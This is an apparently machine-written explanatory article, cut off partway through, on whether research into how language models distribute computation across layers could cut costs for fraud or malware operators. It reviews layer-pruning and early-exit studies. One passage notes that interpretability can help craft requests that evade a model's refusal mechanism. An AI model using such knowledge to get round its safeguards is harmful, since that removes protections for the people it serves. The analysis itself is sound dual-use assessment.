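# Could knowing how language models allocate computation make harmful AI systems more efficient?

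## What computation allocation is and why it could matter for misuse

Computation allocation is how a language model's processing is distributed across its internal parts and the text it handles, and how much each part contributes to the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, have found that some parts contribute much more to the output than others. This matters to engineers because they may be able to remove the parts that contribute little, and a model with fewer parts costs less to run.

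A method that makes a language model cheaper to run can benefit legitimate and harmful users alike. A bank's customer-service assistant and a fraud ring's letter writer can run on copies of the same model, so a method that halves one's computing bill will probably halve the other's. This raises the concern that research on model internals, much of it done for safety, could make harmful AI systems more efficient. Judging this concern requires a rough idea of how these models work and what they cost to run.

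### How a transformer produces a token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and each computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design.

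A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an entry in a table of tokens and then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3 is an open-weight family of models from Meta, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the models without Meta's supervision. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. It has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

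Each layer makes two additions to the vector. An attention component computes an update from the current token and the earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then computes another from the token's own vector. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step in a form that comes down to this:

vector leaving the layer = h + a + m

where h is the vector that enters, a the attention output and m the feed-forward output. A layer cannot overwrite the stream, only add to it, although an addition can cancel something that an earlier layer put there. After the last layer an output table turns the vector into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, draw out why researchers like this structure: the final vector equals the starting one plus the sum of everything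 the layers added, so one can examine each contribution separately.

The attention component has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. This moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

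The cache takes up memory instead. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for its size. By that formula, the 8-billion-parameter Llama stores about 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or roughly a gigabyte for a text of 8,000 tokens. The model's 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and the cache would be four times as large if each head had its own set.

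Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, in which a layer's feed-forward network is split into parallel sub-networks, or experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion for its Mistral Large 4.

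### What a token costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that there are two because each parameter in a matrix requires one multiplication and one addition of the product to a running sum. The same accounting is still standard in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and Erdil applies it to mixture-of-experts models by counting only the active parameters.

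For a model of 8 billion parameters the rule gives 16 billion operations per token. One can check it against the published dimensions of the Llama model:

| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices, 32 layers | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Feed-forward networks, 32 layers | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Output table | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input table | 0.5 | almost none |
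| Total | 8.0 | 15.0 |

The sum is a little under 16 billion operations because the input table requires only a lookup. The rule also leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. Under Erdil's formula, each earlier token adds about half a million operations here, so 1,000 tokens add about 3 per cent. At around 30,000 tokens, the comparisons take as much computation as everything else combined.

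Arithmetic accounts for only part of the time a model takes to run, and for a small operator it may be the smaller part. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a companion page to Erdil's paper, divides the time of a forward pass into arithmetic, memory traffic, communication between chips, and fixed delays. On one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the same Llama model's parameters fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Reading them takes about 5 milliseconds at the 3.3 terabytes per second that Epoch AI uses for this chip, while the arithmetic takes about 16 microseconds at a peak of roughly a thousand trillion operations per second. (Meta's engineers reached 430 trillion per chip in training, which they put at 43 per cent utilisation.) With a single user, the chip therefore spends about 300 times as long reading parameters as it would need for the arithmetic. Providers get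 round this by processing many requests together, since one read of the parameters serves them all. In Erdil's simplest model, the two times are equal at a batch of about 300 requests.

The benefit of a method therefore depends on which resource it saves and who uses it. Someone with one chip and few requests gains from anything that reduces the number of parameters to read. A large provider gains less than one might expect from letting each token stop at a different layer, because the chip must still read a layer if even one token in the batch needs it. Batching also reduces the savings from using only some experts for each token. If tokens are routed to experts independently and evenly, as Erdil assumes, a single request to the Qwen3 model requires reading a sixteenth of the experts in each layer, but a batch of 64 requires reading about 98 per cent of them. All 235 billion parameters must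 still be stored in memory somewhere.

### Equal cost, unequal contribution

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through every layer, so a comma gets as much processing as the last digit of a difficult sum. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) calls this a "uniform compute budget". Each layer also does the same amount of computation, because the matrices are the same sizes in every layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, each layer uses about 436 million operations per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens.

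Csordás and colleagues measure a layer's contribution by comparing the size of what it adds, a + m, with the size of the vector it adds to. In the models they examined, the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first. Efficiency methods target parts that use a lot of computation relative to what they contribute. Layer pruning removes whole layers from a trained model, while early exit stops the computation for a token before the last layer. Removing 8 of the Llama model's 32 layers would save about 3.5 billion of the 15 billion operations per token, 3.5 gigabytes of parameters and a quarter of the key-value cache.

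That arithmetic doesn't show whether the remaining model still performs well. A small addition to the residual stream can still change which token ranks highest, and Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers have little effect on future tokens but that nearly all layers matter for the current one.

Methods that vary computation by token aim to give more to hard tokens and less to easy ones. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) points out that nobody can observe how hard a token is in natural text, so it is unclear whether the harder tokens actually get more computation. On artificial tasks of known difficulty, the paper's models learned to use more computation on harder cases without being given any information about difficulty. However, they failed on inputs of sizes absent from training, even though they used more computation on them.

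### Harmful systems and dual use

A harmful system is an AI system that someone builds or operates to cause harm, such as one used for fraud, malware or covert propaganda. The definition excludes well-meant systems that cause harm by accident. The model inside a harmful system may be an ordinary open-weight model that thousands of other people use for harmless purposes.

Knowledge or a tool has dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Barez and colleagues call the techniques of mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use". The malicious uses they describe mostly involve weakening a model's safeguards, for instance by writing requests that fail to activate the mechanism behind its refusals, and none concern the cost of running a model. Someone could also use knowledge of a model's internals to send inputs that make another person's model waste computation, which the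 victim pays for. The efficiency concern differs from both because the harmful operator runs the model and uses the knowledge to lower their own computing costs.

The concern therefore applies most directly to people who control a model's parameters, whether they downloaded, trained or stole them. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot remove its layers and benefits only if the provider adopts the method and lowers its price.

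### What has to be true for the concern to hold

Four conditions must hold together before a published finding about computation allocation makes harmful systems appreciably more efficient.

The finding must yield a usable method, and a measurement does not always lead to one. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies a model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The median token had settled by the sixth pass, while about a tenth of tokens were still changing at the average depth used in training. A simple rule that stopped each token once it had settled matched the quality of running every token for eight passes, with 38 per cent lower average depth. But a small router trained on the same information saved no computation. Ordinary transformers pose a further obstacle because a token that skips the deep layers leaves no keys and values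 there, so later tokens cannot attend to it at those layers.

The method must also save resources while keeping the output good enough for the operator's task. Someone who sends thousands of crude scam messages can probably tolerate a clumsier model, but someone writing malware needs code that runs. The resource saved must also be one the operator is short of, which for a person with a single chip is more likely to be memory than arithmetic.

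Computing cost must also be what limits the harmful system. If computing makes up a tenth of a fraud operation's expenses, a method that cuts computing costs by 30 per cent cuts the total by 3 per cent. Generating plain text can cost very little. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at which 10,000 messages of 300 tokens cost 60 cents. At the $2.10 per million output tokens that Mistral lists for Mistral Large 4, they cost about six dollars, plus a little for the input. Cutting that to about four dollars is very unlikely to make an unprofitable scam profitable. An operation that runs AI agents around the clock or trains its own models buys far more computation, so a saving could let in actors who could not otherwise afford that level of performance (the access effect).

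Finally, the saving must be one that harmful operators would not soon have had without the finding's publication. Companies that serve models have a strong incentive to look for the same savings, since Erdil notes that total spending on inference now rivals the cost of training and sometimes exceeds it. If one of them would have released an equivalent method six months later, publication gives harmful operators the saving six months earlier. A company might instead keep its method to itself (Erdil suspects that the laboratories already have unpublished models of their own inference costs), in which case publication spreads a method that would otherwise have stayed secret, at least for a time. But much of the efficiency reaches operators through the models they download. Everyone who runs Llama 3, for example, gets the smaller key-value cache without needing to read the research behind it.

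## Measurements inside models: where the computation goes

Researchers use three main methods to find which parts of a model contribute little to its output. They measure the relative size of what each layer adds, switch a layer off and record what changes, or turn the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. These methods require access to the model's internal vectors, which anyone running an open-weight model has, so a harmful operator could repeat most of the measurements described here.

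### How the measurements work

A layer's relative contribution compares its total addition, a + m, with the vector h that enters it:

relative contribution = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. At a value of 0.1, the layer adds something a tenth as long as what it received. Csordás and colleagues also compute the cosine of the angle between the addition and the existing vector. A positive cosine means that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative one that it partly erases it, and a value near zero that it writes in a new direction.

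Relative contributions tend to fall with depth even when later layers are just as useful, because the residual stream is a running sum that gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream after n layers would be √n times as long as one addition, and the relative contribution would be about a third after 10 layers and a ninth after 80. A gradual decline is therefore weak evidence that later layers do less, and a sudden drop is better evidence.

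Switching a layer off gives a more direct test. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally, then run it again while passing the vector around one layer unchanged. For each later layer they compute

relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the later layer adds in the normal run and c′ is what it adds in the altered run. They also compare the output probabilities of the two runs. In a variant, they skip the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measure only the tokens after it. This isolates what the layer's work on earlier tokens contributes to future ones.

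The logit lens turns an intermediate vector into a prediction. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's own final steps too early:

logit lens prediction = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Here Norm is the model's last rescaling step, W is the output table and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The method costs almost nothing because it requires no training. It does assume that intermediate vectors already use the same format as the last one, and Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails. In their example from the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21. Their tuned lens first passes the vector through a learned correction:

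tuned lens prediction = softmax(W · Norm(A · h + b))

The researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to bring its prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. They judge closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The correction has a drawback, because the trained A and b may do some of the computation that the remaining layers would have done. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens for this reason. The aim was to measure how close a layer's vector was to a state from which the answer could be read directly, and a trained correction would instead have estimated what the vector was going to become.

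### Later layers mostly refine the current prediction

Most of the results from Csordás and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The layers' contributions are fairly steady through the first half of the network, drop sharply near the middle, and grow again in the last few layers. The drop is largest in the attention components. The cosine changes sign at about the same depth as the drop. Layers in the latter part of the first half mostly erase what is already in the stream, while layers in the second half mostly strengthen it. The drop is probably too abrupt to be explained entirely by the stream's growing length.

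In the skipping experiments, skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what later layers added, so these layers seem to work largely independently of each other. Skipping one changed the output for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but had almost no effect on future tokens, except for some special layers at the very top. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since the intermediate prediction starts to approach the final one around halfway through the layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information and that the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

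This finding is relevant to early exit, which leaves a token's keys and values missing in the deeper layers it skips. If the deep layers' work on one token barely affects later tokens, crude substitutes for the missing keys and values might be good enough. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because it removed one layer at a time while the rest still ran.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes different things from a shallower one. They took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. The models have 28 and 48 layers, so this meant training more than 1,300 maps, which took 80 GPU-days. The best matches were between layers at similar relative depths. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted a layer halfway up the large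 one. They read this as evidence that the larger model spreads the same computation over more steps. However, a good linear fit shows that two layers hold similar information, not that they compute it in the same way, and the result comes from a single pair of models.

Extra layers seem to help, even if they only make finer adjustments. In a regression over 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance even after they controlled for the widths of the vectors and feed-forward networks.

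Unless otherwise noted, the results come from only 10 random problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. The small sample matters more than usual because the skipping measure takes the largest effect over all tokens and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because some late layers might matter only for rare, deep computations. But a maximum can only rise with more examples, so a layer with a low value on 10 maths problems could still be essential for, say, a programming task.

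The pattern also varies between models. The contributions of later layers fall off less in the Qwen 3 family than in Llama, and Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow the pattern at all. It uses all its layers, its early layers contribute less than its late ones, and it starts to combine information from previous tokens only at around layer 40. Someone who removed layers from the second half of this model because of the Llama results could easily remove the wrong ones.

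### When the next token becomes readable

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) look at individual tokens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. They gave four older models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to record which token ranked first at each layer.

In the first layer, the top-ranked token is usually very common. For Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus ranked first more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Nearly 80 per cent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When a rarer word ranked first at the start, it was almost always replaced. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine".

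The lens itself might produce the guesses. A probe trained to match the final predictions would do best by predicting common words when the vector contained little information, and the offset b could supply those words. The pattern doesn't appear with the logit lens, which puts rarer tokens first in the early layers. To test for bias, Gupta and colleagues trained a new tuned lens for Pythia in which the word "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual. "The" still ranked first in early layers far more often than words of similar weight in the training. This makes it less likely that the probe's training produced the result, although they altered only one word.

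They then recorded the earliest layer at which the model's eventual choice ranked first. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Pythia, it was around layer 27 for the first token of a three-token factual answer, such as "New York City", around layer 20 for the second and around layer 12 for the third. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, "City" is easy to predict. For single-token factual answers, that layer was around 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama3-8B.

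These fact-recall figures cover only answers the models got right. Gupta and colleagues found that in wrong answers, later tokens still generally settled in earlier layers than the first, but multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

Common words rank first in early layers almost by default, so they get an early "first appearance" even if the model has computed very little. An early first appearance therefore doesn't show that a model could stop at layer 5 whenever the next word is "the". Gupta and colleagues checked the last time each token entered first place and found the same ordering, which answers part of this objection. But at layer 1, software can detect only that a common word is in the lead, and for Pythia such a lead is wrong about four times in five. To save computation, the operator needs a way to tell the right early predictions from the wrong ones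 before the later layers have run.

Gupta and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They gave Pythia a multiple-choice question with options A to D and replaced its internal vector at one layer with a vector from a different task, classifying a sentence as positive or negative. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it beyond roughly the middle, the model answered "positive" or "negative". So the vector had fixed the set of possible answers by then, but choosing among them took more layers. The tuned lens located this transition well in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

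### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems draw on later layers, which appears to contradict Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that models use more depth for more complex predictions. The answer affects how an operator could save computation. If every problem uses the same layers in the same way, the operator could look for layers to remove permanently. If the depth varies, permanent removal would harm performance most on hard problems, and letting easy tokens stop early would make more sense.

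Csordás and colleagues condensed their skipping results into a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

where e is the effect of skipping a layer on future tokens and L is the number of layers. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 15. They computed it for competition maths problems at different levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score stayed about the same throughout.

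Difficulty means different things in these studies. Csordás and colleagues compared whole problems, while Gupta and colleagues compared kinds of token within ordinary text and within short answers. Hard and easy maths solutions both contain a mix of easy and hard tokens, so their average depths can match even when depth varies greatly from token to token. For example, if half the tokens in each solution settle at layer 5 and half at layer 20, the average is 12.5 for both.

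They also measured different things. The tuned lens records when the eventual token can first be read from the vector, whereas the depth score records how much each layer's work affects later tokens. A layer can still affect later tokens after the current one has become readable. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in the second half of the network can be necessary for the current token without affecting later ones. Their depth score gives such work almost no weight because it counts only effects on later tokens.

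The choice of models explains much less. Csordás and colleagues got the same flat depth score from Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the Llama3-8B that Gupta and colleagues used. Both groups also used the same collection of facts, MQuAKE, although one counted the steps in a chain of facts and the other counted the tokens in an answer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the methods of Csordás and colleagues to 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared common-sense questions (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and a high-school maths competition (AIME24), and looked for the layer at which a model switches from composing information to refining its prediction. They also found little change with difficulty. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27, show how much depends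 on the measure:

| Where the transition falls | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns from negative to positive | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Logit lens divergence falls below half its maximum | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

On HellaSwag, one measure leaves ten layers after the transition and another leaves one, so an operator hoping to skip those layers would get very different estimates of the savings. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning, the divergence measure also varies widely between benchmarks, placing the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

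Curth and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict with a cleaner test. They generated short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships, and used 100 stories for each number of relationships. Each story ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the correct answer is a single token, here "grandson". The number of relationships sets the difficulty, and the single-token answer removes the need to average over several tokens.

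In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began rising several layers earlier for the easy stories. Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored its original vector at a chosen layer and position to see where this brought back the original answer. For longer stories, information left the altered word at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position earlier on average, but this second result disappeared for stories with a wider mix of relationships. They call the evidence for pretrained models limited, which seems fair.

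Averaging over tokens could plausibly explain why the earlier studies missed an effect of difficulty, but some disagreement remains. Csordás and colleagues also examined single examples, replacing one token's vector with an uninformative average at each layer in turn. In an arithmetic question, all the input tokens stopped mattering at about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation did not use deeper layers than earlier ones. The best reading of these results is that depth clearly varies with the kind of token, and that in some models it may also vary by a few layers with the difficulty of the problem.

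Training can change how a model uses its depth. After Curth and colleagues retrained all the parameters of small GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the models clearly used more layers for harder stories, but they lost their general ability to produce language. Adjusting only the attention components preserved that ability, and answers became readable at about the same depth as before. Measurements made on an open-weight model may therefore not hold for a version that an operator has adapted to one narrow purpose.

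### How much computation does a token need?

One can also ask the question from the outside: how small a model would have predicted this token correctly? Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, did this with 15 models from three families: Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason. They first had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answer maths and programming problems and kept answers that passed an automatic check. Every model in the panel then predicted each token of these answers, always with the correct preceding tokens in front of it. They define a token's sufficient compute as

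sufficient compute = the lowest cost among the models whose top prediction matches the token

with cost in arithmetic operations. This is an upper limit on what the token requires, since some untested and cheaper model might also have matched it.

The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, matched 92 to 95 per cent of the tokens. Across the three families, the 10 per cent of tokens that needed the most computation accounted for 64 to 80 per cent of the total. That range depends heavily on how Du and colleagues counted tokens that no model in the panel matched. They assigned each one twice the computation the largest model uses per token. Even the model that wrote the answers failed to match some tokens, because it had sampled its words with some randomness. On GSM8K, fewer than 8 Qwen tokens in a thousand go unmatched, but under the rule of two operations per parameter, together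 they account for as much computation as more than 2,000 tokens from the smallest model. Without unmatched tokens, computation is still concentrated but much less so, with the share of the top 10 per cent falling to between 51 and 60 per cent for Qwen and between 26 and 32 per cent for the reasoning models.

Du and colleagues tested whether someone could exploit this by letting a small model write most of the text. They had a smaller model take over halfway through a correct answer, then hand back to the 72-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost compared with letting the large model finish by itself.

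| Tokens written by the smaller model | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

When the smallest model wrote the whole answer, accuracy fell by 54 points. A model that matches 95 per cent of tokens misses one in 20 on average. The measurement restores the correct text after every miss, but in actual use the model has to continue from its own mistakes. On programming problems the loss was 61 points, so the apparent saving would be of little use to someone who needs working malware.

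A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote whole answers lost only 5 to 7 points while using roughly a tenth of the large model's arithmetic per token. An operator can get that saving by downloading the smaller model, without knowing anything about model internals. A finding about computation allocation adds to what harmful operators can already do only if it improves on this option.

A more selective scheme does better than a long handover. Du and colleagues gave a controller a list of the positions at which the smallest model would match the large one. The controller used the small model at those positions and the large one elsewhere. It scored 69.6 per cent on 500 maths problems, about the same as the large model alone, and they projected that the time per answer would fall from 19 seconds to about 5. A simpler controller, which used the small model only when that model assigned at least 99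 per cent probability to its prediction, scored 68.4 per cent at 7.6 seconds per answer. Better information about tokens could save the difference in time between the two controllers.

The researchers had to run the large model on every problem before they could make the list, so no operator could use this method in practice. The number of operations per answer also barely fell, from 102 to 97 trillion, because the large model still had to process the tokens it hadn't written before it could continue. It processes those in blocks, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. The scheme would therefore save time for an operator with idle arithmetic capacity, but they would have to keep both models in memory.

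Predicting which tokens need a larger model is hard. Model families tend to agree on them, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.48 after adjustment for position and for how surprising the token was, but simple features such as word length, frequency and the presence of digits explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Du and colleagues also compared their results with FlexiDepth, a system that learns which layers of Llama-3-8B to skip for each token. Tokens that needed larger models tended to get more layers, but the correlation was only about 0.2 overall, ranging from 0.06 on copying tasks to 0.4 on multiplication. A token that only a large model can predict therefore does not necessarily need many layers within a given model.

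### Why a small contribution does not make a layer removable

A small addition can decide the output. When two tokens compete for first place, the gap between their scores is the final vector's component along the direction that separates their entries in the output table. Suppose the vector has length 100 but a component of only 1 along that direction, in favour of the first token. If a late layer adds a vector of length 2 in the opposite direction, the second token wins, although the layer's relative contribution is only 0.02. Another layer could add a vector ten times as long in some other direction without changing the ranking. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that, in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, small additions mattered for the current token about as much as the larger ones before them.

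Reading a prediction early has a similar limitation, because the top token's probability may still change even when the token is already right. Curth and colleagues found that the probability of family words dipped in the last layers of almost all their models and that the remaining probability became more spread out, perhaps because those layers correct overconfidence. Removing such a layer wouldn't affect the output of software that always picks the top token, but it would change the text when software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chat systems commonly do.

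Skipping several layers at once can do more damage than the effects of skipping single layers suggest. If two layers do similar work, skipping either one may cause little damage because the other remains, but skipping both destroys the function. Damage can also accumulate over a long answer, as it did in the handover experiments. Layer pruning tests the joint effects directly, and the result depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad multiple-choice test but a larger one on maths.

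## Engineering experiments: how much can be saved

Some of a language model's computation contributes less to its output than the rest. Engineers have tried to exploit this by removing layers from trained models, ending computation early for easy tokens, and training new models that distribute computation unevenly. Their results are hard to compare because some papers report the number of arithmetic operations avoided, while others report running time and memory use on real hardware. Running time often falls by much less than the number of operations.

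### Removing layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that barely change the direction of the residual stream. For each possible block they computed

angular distance = arccos(c) / π

where c is the cosine of the angle between the vector entering the block and the vector leaving it. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. They removed the block with the smallest distance, connected the layers on either side, and repaired the damage with a little further training, which they call healing. This took 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, and each experiment fitted on a single A100, an older data-centre chip, with 40 gigabytes of memory.

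On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the Llama 2 models kept their scores until about half of their layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Mistral 7B dropped at about 35 per cent and the Qwen models at about 20 per cent. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the score of Llama 2 70B fell however few layers were removed. Its predictions of ordinary web text also got steadily worse as more layers were removed, so those layers did something that MMLU doesn't test.

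Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which removes the deepest layers except the last one and then heals the model. It requires no measurements, and the operator never has to run the full model. It did badly before healing, but afterwards it nearly matched the method based on angular distance. So for these models, measuring the layers added little beyond the rule of thumb that deep layers are easier to remove.

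In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar score for single layers. The score, Block Influence, is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. They removed the layers with the lowest scores. They also measured how removing layers changed the speed of a 32-layer version of Llama 2 7B with each parameter stored in 4 bits. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

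| Layers removed | Perplexity | MMLU score (%) | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 43.2 | 4,331 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 41.6 | 4,681 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 22.3 | 41.7 | 5,046 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 5,147 | 1.19 |

If time were proportional to the number of layers, removing 8 of 32 would make the model 1.33 times as fast. The measured gain is about half of that, probably because pruning doesn't shrink the output table or shorten the fixed delays. In the table, the model with nine layers removed scores slightly higher on MMLU than the intact one, although its perplexity has risen fivefold, so MMLU can be misleading here. In a separate test at full precision, removing about the same share of Llama 2 7B cut its summarization score from 19.4 to 0.7.

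Better choices of layers help a good deal, as Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, have shown. They grouped layers in pairs and tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, enough to find the best choice by exhaustive search. They ran the search both with and without a cheap repair from an earlier method called ReplaceMe, which fits a matrix T so that

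y + m·T ≈ h′

where m is the feed-forward output of the last layer before the gap, y is the rest of the vector at that point, and h′ is the vector that the removed layers would have produced. The software then merges T into the weights of the layer before the gap, so the repair adds no parameters and requires no training in the usual sense.

Without the repair, removing two nearby pairs of layers usually does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and the best choices for larger cuts are spread over two or three places. With the repair, one matrix can stand in for a whole run of layers, and the best choice becomes a single block or a block plus one short run. The perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B, which starts at 13.7, were:

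| Choice of layers | 8 of 32 removed | 10 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplaceMe's choice, repaired | 40.4 | 61.9 | 94.0 |
| Best choice without repair | 33.6 | 53.0 | 84.2 |
| The same layers, repaired | 26.8 | 32.5 | 44.1 |
| Best choice with repair | 22.2 | 28.3 | 35.1 |

With eight layers removed, the best choice avoids about two thirds of the damage that ReplaceMe's choice causes, but perplexity still rises by more than 60 per cent. Under this kind of repair, a deeper understanding of the model could not lead to a better set of pairs. A simple greedy search gets within 0.2 per cent of the optimum on this model. It removes one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal does the least damage. Removing 8 of 32 layers this way means testing 228 candidates on a short text, which someone can do by trial and error on a single chip, without any theory of what the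 layers do.

### What pruning does to reasoning

Perplexity on encyclopaedia text is a poor guide to whether a pruned model can solve problems. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models' problem-solving in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, under conditions close to those of a small operator, with one 80-gigabyte chip and no access to the developer's training data. They removed a quarter of the layers and retrained each model on answers that its unpruned version had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that required a written answer, such as maths and programming.

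They then made recovery easier by retraining all the parameters on GSM8K's training problems. The pruned Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4, and Mistral 7B reached 11.3, compared with 46.1. Much longer retraining may not be enough either. After about 94 billion tokens of further training, Minitron, a published model with half of Llama 3.1's layers, scored roughly half as high as the original on GSM8K and a third as high on a programming test. Shrestha and colleagues treat Minitron only as suggestive evidence, because its makers chose the layers and the training data differently.

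Men and colleagues suspected that pruning hurts these tasks so much more because errors accumulate over a long answer. That probably explains some of the loss, but Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B still tolerated pruning on MMLU when it had to write out its reasoning before answering. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer, before any error could accumulate. Accuracy still fell sharply when they removed certain layers near the middle of Llama. Removing layer 23 of the Qwen model caused a surge of unbalanced parentheses in its code. Some layers evidently carry specific skills, and they will look useless on a benchmark that doesn't use those skills.

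Removing any single layer mostly left summaries intact in these experiments, so light pruning might work for a harmful system that only needs to produce simple text, but it saves little time.

The same approach works on smaller parts of a model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text. Removing these heads left accuracy close to normal, while removing other heads sometimes reduced it. Removing heads can save less computation, though, because all the attention matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama together account for less than a fifth of the operations per token.

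### Letting tokens leave early

Early exit needs a rule for when a token may stop. Software usually applies one of this form to the prediction at an intermediate layer:

stop at the first layer where confidence ≥ λ

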